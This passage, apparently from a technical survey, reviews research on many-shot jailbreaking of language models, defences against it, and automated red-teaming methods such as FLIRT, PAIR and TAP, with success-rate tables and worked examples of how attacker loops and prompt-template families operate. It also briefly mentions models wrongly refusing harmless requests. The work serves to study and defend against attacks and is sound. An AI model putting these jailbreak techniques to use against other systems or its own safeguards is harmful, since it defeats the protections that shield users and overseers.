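where p_h and p_s are the success rates in the harmful and safe modes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), called a sigmoid, turns log-odds into a probability. It gives an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

In this account, safe examples subtract from the log-odds. Examples that resemble one another partly repeat the same evidence, so a varied set should count for more. Both predictions held in tests on seven models that accept images as well as text. On GPT-5.4, for example, prompts with eight harmful text examples succeeded 26% of the time when the examples all came from one category of harm and 42% when they came from eight categories.

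The next table gives attack success rates on three of the models as the number of harmful text examples grew.

| Examples | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 3.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 19% | 11% |
| 4 | 44% | 38% | 29% |
| 8 | 53% | 40% | 36% |
| 12 | 62% | 51% | 47% |

Zhang and colleagues also altered the inputs to strengthen the attack, which probably explains why it sometimes worked with no examples. They present the steady rise as confirmation of their formula, but the formula fits only roughly, because the odds of success did not grow by a steady factor. The same was true of Vicuna under the In-Context Attack. On GPT-5.4, successive groups of four examples multiplied the odds by 3.4, 1.3 and 1.6. The first four examples had the largest effect on all seven models. A ceiling on success in the harmful mode could explain some of the slowdown.

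Zhang and colleagues grouped the internal states of Qwen3-VL-8B under different prompts and found that two clusters described them better than one, three or four. This is some evidence for the idea of two modes, but two clusters might also appear simply because a model either answers or refuses a request.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build the slowdown into the law. In their version, the log-odds of the harmful behaviour after n examples are

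b + γn^s

where b is the starting value, γ is the strength of the evidence, and s is less than 1, so that each new example adds less than the one before. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that b = −4, γ = 0.5 and s = 0.5. The probability of the behaviour is 2% with no examples, 12% with 16, 50% with 64 and 98% with 256. If safety training lowers b to −8, the halfway point moves from 64 examples to 256. This is the same lesson as the power law gave, since doubling the target's initial reluctance makes the attacker use four times as many examples and does not stop the attack.

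They tested the law on Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no personality questions and up to 128 examples. They also used activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity, to push it towards or away from each personality. The law predicted how many examples would make the behaviour more likely than not, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers.

This prediction is impressive but limited. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the law to most steering strengths and predicted the rest on the same model. They did not test it on new models. A developer could use the method to estimate how an already measured model would respond to a longer prompt. For a very long prompt, however, the sigmoid and power laws would give different estimates, because under the sigmoid law the loss eventually falls faster than any power of n.

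### Training the target to resist

Ordinary safety training raises the intercept of the power law. Anil and colleagues measured the power law at several points during supervised training, in which a model imitates good replies, and during reinforcement learning, in which it is rewarded for them. Both methods made harmful replies less likely when the prompt had few examples, but neither reduced the slope. Arora and colleagues found much the same when they compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training. Training lowered the model's initial weight on harmful behaviour, but the behaviour still returned when the prompt had enough examples.

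Anil and colleagues then trained a model to resist the attack. They collected harmless replies to many-shot prompts with up to 10 examples, trained the model on them, and tested it on prompts with up to 30. Over up to 1.07 billion training tokens, the intercept rose but the slope barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, using a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result, even when many-shot prompts made up half the training mix.

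*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a better result on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the model on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some in which the assistant recovers after a long run of bad examples. They also tested input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips user text of the special markers that separate speakers' turns. The attacker then has to imitate the markers with ordinary text, so half of the attacks in the training set used imitations.

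The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged inappropriate after 48 examples, or after 28 examples for the third set of harmful requests.

| Requests | No defence | Sanitisation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

The training also flattened the slope, in most cases to about zero. The trained model did as well as the original on a puzzle that it could solve only by working out the rule from the prompt. This is evidence that a model can become resistant without losing in-context learning, although one puzzle is a narrow test. The trained model also refused fewer harmless requests. The main drawback was in long ordinary conversations, where the judge preferred the original model's replies by 53% to 22%.

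Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from the earlier result to the imitation markers in their training set. Another possible reason is the length of the training prompts. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples, or 65 insults, and tested on 48. Because Ackerman and Panickssery never tested their model on attacks longer than those in its training set, their results don't show whether resistance carries over to longer attacks, which is what the slope is supposed to measure.

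Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 examples because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope did not disappear, and they estimate from it that the attack would begin to work again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They took comfort in believing that such a prompt would not fit, but Kim and colleagues ran models from the same Llama 3.1 family at up to 128,000 tokens.

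Sanitisation worked well on the harmful requests, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this was partly because a small model has trouble understanding unfamiliar markers. Changing the markers did not protect Claude 2.0, and if anything made the attack more effective. Removing markers from a user's text also does not stop a caller from submitting an invented history as separate messages in the API's own format.

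Meta reported success with similar training before either of these problems was clear. According to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe examples reduced violations significantly, "effectively neutralizing" longer attacks even at 256 examples. But in outside tests, Llama 3.1 8B, which had Meta's safety training, still insulted users 96% of the time after 48 examples, and Arora and colleagues brought back its suppressed behaviour. Meta may have trained against harmful requests but not insults or personality questions, and its method may work better on the larger models.

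### Changing the prompt

A developer can also add text around a caller's prompt without retraining the model. Anil and colleagues tested the In-Context Defense by putting 20 example refusals before a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. A warning before and after the attack, saying that the model might be facing a trick and was free to refuse, lowered it to 2%.

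The warning was a few sentences long, so its effect is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a comparable amount of evidence can offset hundreds of examples. But the attackers in this test did not know about the warning, so they could not adapt to it. Anil and colleagues also did not measure whether the warning made the model refuse harmless requests.

Position may explain part of the difference, since the refusals came before the attack and part of the warning came after it. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that adding one fixed safety example at the end of the prompt substantially reduces the success of such attacks on both open and API models, with little loss of usefulness. According to the study, harmful examples move the model's internal representation of the request away from the region associated with refusal, much as fine-tuning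 would, and the safety example moves it back.

Zhang and colleagues found that adding eight safe examples to every prompt lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on general benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.4. They therefore trained a detector to estimate each prompt's risk. Low-risk prompts go through unchanged, high-risk ones may be refused, and only those in between get the safe examples, which go after the caller's own. This cut the success rate of text attacks from 53% to 24%, compared with 41% with the In-Context Defense, and left the benchmark score at 71.5. An attack that works about a quarter of the time is still a serious problem, because a caller can try again.

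### Newer models

Anil and colleagues briefed other developers on the attack when they discovered it, so companies have had since 2024 to train against it. The evidence on whether they succeeded is indirect. Zhang and colleagues found that harmful examples still influenced GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 in 2026, but they altered the inputs and used at most 12 examples. Adversa AI's low success rate for the original In-Context Attack suggests that recent models resist a few plain examples, but it is weak evidence about how they respond to a few hundred.

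None of these studies tested hundreds of plain examples on GPT-6 or on the Claude models of late 2026. Tests with only a few examples cannot show whether these models would resist hundreds, since Claude 2.0 also looked safe after four.

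## Teaching an attacker model by example

A tester can put the examples in an attacker model's prompt instead of the target's, and send the target only the question the attacker writes.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) set out the basic design. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it, and until then people had mostly written the attacks. Perez, Huang and colleagues wanted to find any question that would make a chatbot say something offensive, including questions human testers had not thought of, rather than start from a list of goals.

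### Sampling from earlier successes

The attacker model writes a question, the target replies, and a judge scores the reply. In the main experiments, the attacker and the target were both Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A handwritten prompt turned the target into a chatbot, so it had none of the refusal training that later models receive. The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability that a reply was offensive.

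In the first round, called zero-shot generation, the attacker model saw a short instruction and no examples. It wrote 500,000 different questions, of which 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

The second round used these questions as examples. For each new question, the software drew five old ones from the pool and put them in the attacker model's prompt, and the model then added another in the same vein. Perez and colleagues call this stochastic few-shot generation. "Stochastic" refers to the random draw, which favours questions that did well in the first round. The chance of drawing a question is proportional to

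exp(score/T)

where the score is the judge's probability that the reply was offensive, and T is a number called the temperature. If two questions differ in score by d, the better one is e^(d/T) times as likely to be drawn. At a very high temperature the scores hardly matter, and at a very low one the draw nearly always takes the top-scoring questions.

Suppose that 4% of the pool scored 0.9 and the rest scored 0.1. At T = 1, a high-scoring question is only 2.2 times as likely to be drawn as a low-scoring one, so 92% of the examples would be failures. At T = 0.1, a high-scoring question is about 3,000 times as likely to be drawn, and 99% of the examples would be successes. Lowering T further mainly changes which successes are drawn. A question scoring 0.99 is 2.5 times as likely to be drawn as one scoring 0.90 at T = 0.1, and about 8,000 times as likely at T = 0.01.

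Perez and colleagues used T = 0.1 with the large attacker model, and the share of offensive replies rose from 3.7% to 7.7%. They tried other temperatures with a smaller, 7-billion-parameter attacker model. In the table, word overlap measures how much wording each question shares with the most similar one in a sample of the others, so a higher figure means less varied questions.

| Examples shown to the attacker model | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Word overlap |
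|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 4.8% | 32.5 |
| Drawn at T = 1 | 5.4% | 6.8% | 33.1 |
| Drawn at T = 0.1 | 9.8% | 16.0% | 33.0 |
| Drawn at T = 0.01 | 11.4% | 24.2% | 32.8 |
| Drawn at T = 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |

In principle, lowering the temperature raises success but reduces variety, because the examples keep coming from a small group of top questions. In this experiment variety barely changed, probably because the pool was large (4.3% of 500,000 is more than 20,000 successful questions) and the software drew a new set of five each time. The attacker model's questions also never went back into the pool, so it was not imitating its own output.

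The questions themselves became more offensive, with more than a third of them offensive at the lowest temperature. That matters for newer targets, because a blunt question is easier to filter out or refuse than an innocent-looking one. But with the large attacker model, the results at T = 0.1 imply that about half of the increase in offensive replies came from inoffensive questions, which drew such replies 5.6% of the time, up from 3.2% without examples.

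Questions written by people paid to provoke chatbots drew an offensive reply 11.7% of the time, and the small attacker model did about as well at low temperatures. The two approaches also exposed different weaknesses. In the automated test, 37 of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies never occurred in the human testers' conversations.

The method needs only the target's text output, so it works with black-box access, but half a million calls is a lot for an outsider. Perez and colleagues see this as an advantage for developers, who can test their own models without the rate limits that customers face.

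### Updating the examples after each success

*FLIRT* (Feedback Loop In-context Red Teaming), by Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), starts with a handful of handwritten examples instead of the large pool. The attacker model writes a new prompt from them, the target responds, and the judge decides whether the response is unsafe. If it is, the new prompt may replace one of the examples, and the attacker model writes its next prompt from the updated list. Mehrabi and colleagues presented FLIRT at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in 2024.

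Mehrabi and colleagues compare four rules for updating the list:

- **First in, first out (FIFO).** The new prompt joins the end of the list and the oldest example leaves. With four examples, four successes are enough to remove everything the human wrote, so the prompts can drift away from what the tester had in mind.
- **Last in, first out (LIFO).** The new prompt replaces only the most recent example. The others never change, which keeps the prompts close to the original intent.
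- **Scoring.** The new prompt replaces whichever example makes the list as a whole score highest, provided that this improves on the current list.
- **Scoring-LIFO.** The new prompt replaces the most recent example, but only if the list's score improves. If nothing has changed for several rounds, the software forces a replacement.

The score of a list X is a weighted sum of objectives:

Score(X) = λ₁O₁(X) + λ₂O₂(X) + … + λₙOₙ(X)

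Each O measures something the tester wants from the list, and each λ sets how much it counts. The basic version has one objective, attack effectiveness, which is the sum of the judge's scores for the individual examples. With m examples, the scoring rule compares m + 1 lists, the current one plus the m lists in which the new prompt replaces one example. When every objective is a sum over individual examples, the software only needs to compare the new prompt with the lowest-scoring example, which it replaces if the new prompt scores higher.

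For example, suppose a tester is looking for questions that make a model name green, which its developer has trained it never to do. The list holds four questions with invented scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, which add up to 1.8. The attacker model writes a new question that scores 0.6. Replacing each of the four in turn would give totals of 2.2, 1.9, 1.7 and 2.0. The new question replaces the one that scored 0.2, because that gives the highest total.

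The next table shows what each rule would do with this question and with a second success that scores 0.55. The example that scored 0.2 is the oldest, and the one that scored 0.4 is the most recent.

| Rule | After the 0.6 | After the 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 0.5, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.55 |
| LIFO | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.55 |
| Scoring | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.55 |
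| Scoring-LIFO | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 |

The scoring rule is the only one that never makes the list worse. LIFO replaces an example scoring 0.6 with one scoring 0.55 and never removes the weak example scoring 0.2. FIFO would soon remove the example scoring 0.7.

### Results on image generators

The main tests of FLIRT were on image generators, not language models. The targets were Stable Diffusion, which turns a written description into a picture, and four versions of it with increasingly strong safety measures. The attacker model was GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters. An attempt succeeded if either of two image classifiers labeled the picture unsafe. Each rule ran for 1,000 rounds from each of three sets of starting examples.

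The table gives average success rates and the share of prompts that were unique, for ordinary Stable Diffusion and for the version with the strongest safety measures.

| Method | Ordinary: success | Ordinary: unique | Strongest safety: success | Strongest safety: unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 54.2% | 40.3% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| LIFO | 63.1% | 94.2% | 33.3% | 97.2% |
| Scoring | 85.2% | 57.1% | 41.0% | 88.8% |
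| Scoring-LIFO | 69.7% | 97.3% | 34.6% | 96.8% |
| Stochastic few-shot | 33.6% | 97.8% | 14.1% | 98.0% |

On ordinary Stable Diffusion, the scoring rule succeeded two and a half times as often as the older sampling method, but it repeated itself far more. The method with the highest success rate is therefore not necessarily the best for finding many different successful prompts. If 57.1% of its 1,000 prompts were unique, the scoring rule produced at most 571 different successful prompts. Scoring-LIFO produced 973 different prompts, and only 303 of its prompts failed, so at least 670 were both different and successful. The older method produced at most 336. These counts treat a prompt with one changed word as new, so they overstate the real variety.

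The comparison is somewhat unfair to stochastic few-shot generation, because Mehrabi and colleagues gave it a pool of 1,000 prompts, while Perez and colleagues had used 500,000. A small pool may contain few successes against a well-defended target, and changing the temperature can't fix that because the method draws only on what the first round found. FLIRT can build on one lucky success, which is an advantage for anyone with a limited query budget. It also used half as many calls, since the older method needed 1,000 to score its pool and 1,000 more to test the results. But the experiment does not show how the older method would do with the large pool it was designed for.

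The starting examples also made a big difference. For LIFO on ordinary Stable Diffusion, the standard deviation across the three starting sets was 26.7 percentage points, so its lead over FIFO could easily be due to chance, as could FIFO's lead on the safest version. The gap between scoring and the older method on the ordinary version is much larger than the spread. In another test by Mehrabi and colleagues, the scoring rule reached a success rate above 40% when all the starting examples had failed, and above 90% when two of the four had succeeded.

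Because every update depends on the judge, a bad judge could misdirect the whole search. To test this, Mehrabi and colleagues flipped a random 20% of the judge's verdicts, and the scoring rule still reached 77.6%. Consistent errors are harder to handle than random ones. If a judge consistently mistakes one kind of harmless output for harmful output, prompts that produce it will score well and become examples for generating more of the same. Perez and colleagues therefore advise using an unreliable classifier only to find candidates, which other classifiers or people then check.

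### Results on language models

Mehrabi and colleagues ran only one test on a language model, using GPT-Neo as both attacker and target and counting the replies that a classifier judged toxic. All four rules beat stochastic few-shot generation by a wide margin. This shows that the loop can find prompts that lead to toxic text. But GPT-Neo is a small model that only continues text, so the test provides little evidence about whether the loop can overcome trained refusals.

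In *Be a Multitude to Itself*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) later tested the four rules on seven language models, including GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the attacker model. The table shows their averages beside the GPT-Neo results. Li and colleagues measured variety by how much the prompts differed in meaning, with higher numbers indicating more variety.

| Method | GPT-Neo: success | GPT-Neo: unique | Seven models: success | Seven models: variety |
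|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIFO | 38.8% | 93.8% | 47% | 0.19 |
| LIFO | 46.2% | 94.4% | 32% | 0.14 |
| Scoring | 50.9% | 84.8% | 45% | 0.46 |
| Scoring-LIFO | 52.4% | 95.3% | 32% | 0.20 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 9.9% | 100% | – | – |

The rankings nearly reverse. Scoring-LIFO had the highest success rate on GPT-Neo but tied for the lowest on the seven models, while scoring went from producing the least varied prompts of FLIRT's rules to producing the most varied by far. Different measures of variety may explain part of this. Under LIFO, most of the examples never change, so the attacker model can keep rewording the same few ideas. Each rewording counts as a unique prompt but adds little variety in meaning. Li and colleagues were also testing FLIRT as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to make it perform as well as possible. The evidence does not show that any of the four rules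 is best for language models.

Neither FLIRT nor the original sampling method starts from a particular goal. *HarmBench* (2024) tested a version of stochastic few-shot generation that does. Across 21 open models, its published figures give an average ASR of 38% with examples and 30% without. PAIR, which refines a prompt for a single goal, averaged 46%. Examples raised the ASR by fewer percentage points on the most resistant models, such as Llama 2 7B, where it was 4.3% with examples and 2.0% without.

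One of the 21 models was trained specifically to resist the triggers that GCG finds. The training cut GCG's success rate from 69.5% to 5.5%, but it cut the success rate of stochastic few-shot generation only from 62.0% to 43.5%. A model trained to resist gibberish strings may still answer a fluent question, so developers have good reason to test with both methods.

The most recent results for FLIRT come from Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues (2026), in *FERRET*, a Meta study with the same first author as FLIRT. They gave FLIRT a set of attack strategies and the ability to send images, then ran it on three chat models, none of them current. FLIRT succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on Llama 4 Maverick, 12.1% on GPT-4o and 9.8% on Claude 3 Haiku. These figures come from automated scoring, and the one for Maverick may be too high, since people who rated 250 of the attempts on that model counted only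 4.8% as successes.

FERRET uses FLIRT's feedback loop to choose how to open a conversation, then continues the conversation for several turns. One experiment varied which past attempts the attacker model was given. Its success rate on Maverick was 33.0% with only successes, 21.7% with a random mix of attempts labelled as successes or failures, and 16.2% with only failures. The labelled mix did worse than successes alone in this test, even though the failures could have shown the model what to avoid.

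Developers use the method to test their own models. According to Amazon's technical report *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), its testers start with prompts that human evaluators have flagged and pass the successful ones on to the next round. They have extended FLIRT to longer conversations, several languages, and inputs other than text, and they also use it to look for harmless requests that the models wrongly refuse.

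### Why success costs variety

An attacker who wants one forbidden answer can keep repeating whatever works, but a developer needs to find different weaknesses, because fixing one leaves the others in place.

The lack of variety was clearest when Perez and colleagues trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The success rate rose to 42.3%, more than five times the rate when it was taught by example, but the model kept asking one kind of question that worked, and 78% of its questions contained the same word.

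Two studies from November 2026 examined how this happens. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only success. The target, a small Phi model, was trained at the same time to resist it. In three runs, the attacks' variety, measured by how far apart they were in meaning, fell to between 61% and 63% of its starting level while success kept rising.

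In the follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) compared the successful attacks with all the attacks in the same batch. The successful ones were more alike in all 72 comparisons drawn from the earlier runs, starting with the first batch. Over the first half of training, new attacks that most resembled an earlier success also succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than the rest. An attacker model that imitates its successes therefore learns from a narrower set of attacks than it started with, and its next successes come from an even narrower set.

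Tava's attacker learned through changes to its weights, but the same reasoning should apply to FLIRT, where successful prompts become the examples. The effect may even be stronger there, since everything the attacker model has learned is contained in four example slots, and two or three near-copies can fill most of them. Stochastic few-shot generation avoids the most severe form of this effect by drawing examples from a large pool that never changes.

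The attacker may also lose variety faster when the target doesn't change. When Tava left the target untrained, the attacker's variety fell to 50% of its starting level after 12 updates to the attacker, compared with 89% when the target was learning too. After 24 updates the two were about equal, at 52% and 55%. Testing a fixed model through an API resembles the run with the untrained target. But Tava ran each version only once, and the runs had begun to differ before the target's first update, so the early gap may be partly due to chance.

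FLIRT addresses this by adding a diversity term to the objective. The term sums 1 minus the similarity over every pair of examples in the list, so a list of near-copies scores badly. In the example with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, suppose that every pair has a similarity of 0.3. Each of the six pairs contributes 0.7, for a total of 4.2. Suppose also that the new question, which scores 0.6, has a similarity of 0.9 to the example scoring 0.7 and 0.3 to the others. Replacing the example scoring 0.2 with the new question would raise effectiveness by 0.4 but lower the diversity term by 0.6.

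If diversity has a weight of 0.5, the net change is 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1, so the near-copy joins the list. If the weight is 1, the net change is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and no other replacement improves the list, so the list stays the same. The shortcut doesn't work when the objective includes diversity, because the value of an example then depends on what else is in the list. The software has to compare all five lists.

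When Mehrabi and colleagues raised the weight on diversity, the share of unique prompts rose and the success rate fell. The same mechanism can also favour prompts that a toxicity filter rates as harmless. For ordinary Stable Diffusion, this reduced the share of toxic prompts from 82.7% to 6.7% and the success rate from 93.2% to 53.6%. Checking only the words of a prompt would therefore miss many of the attacks.

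The trade-off between variety and success differs between attacker models. With no diversity term in the scoring rule, the open model BLOOM produced only 3.9% unique prompts when attacking the weakest of the safer image generators. When Falcon, a larger open model, attacked the same target, 90.5% of its prompts were unique, and it succeeded more often (95.4% against 86.6%). *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) also found that, among attacker models trained by reinforcement learning, the more successful ones tended to produce more varied successful attacks. However, an untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained model.

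Other researchers have trained the attacker for variety. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a novelty reward that shrinks as the attacker repeats itself, which pushes it towards questions it has not tried. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first generates many different ideas from a few examples. Most of these ideas fail, and reinforcement learning then makes the attacks effective.

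Examples can also increase variety when they are used to show the attacker model what it has already covered. *SIRAJ* (2025) did this when testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Showing the attacker model its earlier test cases raised the average number of distinct tool-use sequences from 18.3 to 28.4.

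## Templates and refinement from the target's replies

FLIRT and stochastic few-shot generation look for any question that draws a bad reply. An attacker usually wants an answer to a particular request, and the simplest tool for that is a prompt template, a fixed structure with slots to fill for each request.

One of the two uses of a template is to wrap the question sent to the target. To attack the model trained never to name green, an attacker writes a block of text with a gap and fills the gap with a question about grass, limes or traffic lights. This takes one call per goal and no search.

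The other use of a template is to prompt an attacker model. Its slots hold the goal, the prompts tried so far, the target's replies and the judge's scores, and the attacker model answers with the next prompt to try. The target never receives this template. Unlike a wrapper, which stays the same whatever the target replies, it gives the attacker model each reply to use in the next attempt.

### Families of wrapper, and why they age

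In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort handwritten techniques into seven families by how they work. They then had 48 master's students spend two hours each attacking Minerva 7B, a small Italian and English model. Some tasks were harmless, such as making the model reveal a hidden word. The attacks succeeded in 185 of 1,364 conversations.

| Family | General idea | Conversations | Success rate |
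|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fiction | Give the model a role or an invented setting | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Set another instruction against the safety training | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Bury the request in a complicated task | 289 | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | Argue with the model or put pressure on it | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Prepare the conversation with misleading content | 198 | 17.2% |
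| Obfuscation | Disguise the words of the request | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claim special authority | 100 | 11.0% |
| No technique | Ask directly | 110 | 6.4% |

"Data poisoning" here refers to poisoning the conversation, not the training data, and includes many-shot jailbreaking. Every family of techniques did better than asking directly, but their order means little because most conversations combined several techniques and so count in several rows. The gap between the highest and lowest families is also based on only 34 and 13 successes, respectively.

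Differences between target models are much larger. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 methods on eight models with 160 questions. Three of the methods were the most popular templates on a website that collected them. The best of the three succeeded on 99% of the questions with Vicuna and GPT-3.5, 62% with GPT-4, and none with Llama 3.

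The zero is surprising because Llama 3 answered 39% of the same questions when asked plainly (some concern subjects that most models will discuss, such as political activities). Llama 3 therefore seems to have learned to recognise the template and refuse whatever is inside it, so an attacker would have done better without one.

A wrapper is easy to recognise because it is long and most of its text is the same every time. The three popular templates averaged 677 tokens, compared with 15 for a bare question. Once a template is public, a developer can train a model to refuse it or a filter to catch it. When Chu and colleagues put a small classifier in front of the targets, the success rates of the handwritten templates, and of nearly all the methods that start from them, fell to about zero. The success rate of TAP, which writes a new prompt for each goal, fell only from 64% to 59%.

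They also repeated their tests every two weeks. When OpenAI moved GPT-3.5 to a new version in February 2024, the handwritten templates largely stopped working, while PAIR and TAP still worked fairly well. GPT-4 stayed on the same version throughout, and the templates worked on it about as well at the end as at the beginning. Updates seem to make templates fail, and a template can keep working as long as the developer doesn't change the model.

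An update can also change which templates work, even if the developer doesn't try to block any. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ranked 91 templates by how well they worked on different models. The rankings had a correlation of 0.98 for the most closely related pairs of models, but only 0.71 to 0.74 for the others. The templates that worked best for an attacker before are therefore a less reliable guide after a developer moves to a different base model.

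Some templates start to work as models improve. Three of the four obfuscation methods that Chu and colleagues tested never exceeded a 21% success rate on the five open models, but reached between 49% and 76% on GPT-4, which could read the disguised text. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) retested 11 published methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success generally fell with newer models, but that small models sometimes resisted better than large ones because they could not follow the more complicated prompts.

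### PAIR: refining one prompt

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, replaces the fixed wrapper with a loop. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed it to need only black-box access, both to the target and to the attacker model. For each goal, it works as follows:

1. The attacker model reads the goal and the record of earlier attempts, and writes a prompt.
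2. The target replies to that prompt alone, with no knowledge of the earlier ones.
3. The judge gives the prompt and reply a score of 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 1, the loop stops. After a 0, the software adds the prompt, the reply and the score to the record, and the attacker model tries again.

In symbols, the record after k attempts is

C = [(P₁, R₁, S₁), …, (Pₖ, Rₖ, Sₖ)]

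where P is a prompt, R the reply to it and S its score. The attacker model draws the next prompt from its own distribution given C. Whatever it learns about the target, it learns in context from this record.

PAIR's loop stops at the first success, so every score in the record is 0. The record therefore shows the attacker model only its own failures, whereas FLIRT shows it only successes. Seeing only failures may be a handicap, since in the FERRET experiment the attacker model did about half as well with past failures as with past successes. But PAIR's failures all concern the current goal, and the replies give some indication of what made the target refuse.

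The attacker model's instructions include a few handwritten examples of prompts and improvements, and a direction to assess its last attempt before writing the next. Chao and colleagues tested both on Vicuna. The full method succeeded on 93% of goals, compared with 76% without the examples and 87% without the assessment. The full method had scored 88% in their main experiment, so the six-point drop without the assessment could be noise. Removing the examples had a clearer effect, and the prompts written without them were blunter and less inventive.

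An attacker with 90 calls can use them for a few long conversations or many short ones. Chao and colleagues recommend 30 separate runs, called streams, of at most three attempts each. Most successes came on the first or second attempt, and in very long runs the attacker model kept repeating itself.

An invented example shows why short runs can be better. Suppose one run in ten starts from a promising idea for getting the model to say "green", each attempt in such a run has a 30% chance of working, and the other runs never work. Thirty runs of three attempts succeed 87% of the time. Three runs of thirty attempts use the same number of calls but succeed only 27% of the time, because usually none of the three starts from a promising idea.

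This also means that refinement contributes less to PAIR's success than the method's name suggests. Each run allows three attempts, so the "growing record" holds at most two failures when the attacker model uses it. Much of PAIR's success probably comes from writing many different first prompts. Chao and colleagues argue that the exchange between the two models is essential, but their published comparisons do not include a version that writes 90 first prompts without refining any of them.

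The next table gives PAIR's results on 100 goals from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The attacker was Mixtral, an open model. The published query counts cover only the goals on which PAIR succeeded, so the last column adds the queries for the failed goals, assuming that each used all 90.

| Target | Success rate | Calls per success, as published | Calls per success, with failures |
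|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 10 | 22 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 24 | 57 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33 | 119 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24 | 121 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 56 | About 2,200 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 14 | About 2,900 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – | – |

Claude 1 was far harder to attack than GPT-4, although its published count makes it look easier. On Vicuna, GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal and succeeded on 56% of goals, while PAIR took about half a minute and cost about three cents per success.

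The judge was Llama Guard, a safety classifier. When checked against human labels on 100 replies, it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so the measured success rates may be too low. A missed jailbreak also leads to unnecessary calls, because the loop continues after it has succeeded.

The success rate also depends on the attacker model. With Vicuna as the target, Mixtral succeeded on 88% of goals, the much smaller Vicuna on 78%, and GPT-3.5, the largest of the three attackers, on 69%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered with the attack and that the model had more trouble keeping to the required format.

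### TAP: branching and pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, turned PAIR's single line of attempts into a tree. Their method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), adds a model called the evaluator, which also serves as the judge. Each round has four steps:

1. **Branch.** For every prompt kept from the last round, the attacker model writes four variations.
2. **Prune off-topic prompts.** The evaluator removes variations that no longer ask for what the goal asks for.
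3. **Send and score.** The remaining prompts go to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A 10 counts as a jailbreak and ends the search.
4. **Prune weak prompts.** The software keeps the ten prompts with the highest scores and discards the rest.

PAIR is the special case of TAP with one variation per round and no pruning. Each branch in TAP keeps its own record, and the graded scores guide the search even when every attempt has failed.

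Pruning saves queries because the evaluator removes off-topic prompts before they reach the target. Ten prompts with four variations each make 40 candidates. If the evaluator finds 25 of them off-topic, the target receives 15 calls instead of 40. The attacker still has to generate and check all 40, so pruning reduces only the calls to the target, which its developer can count and limit.

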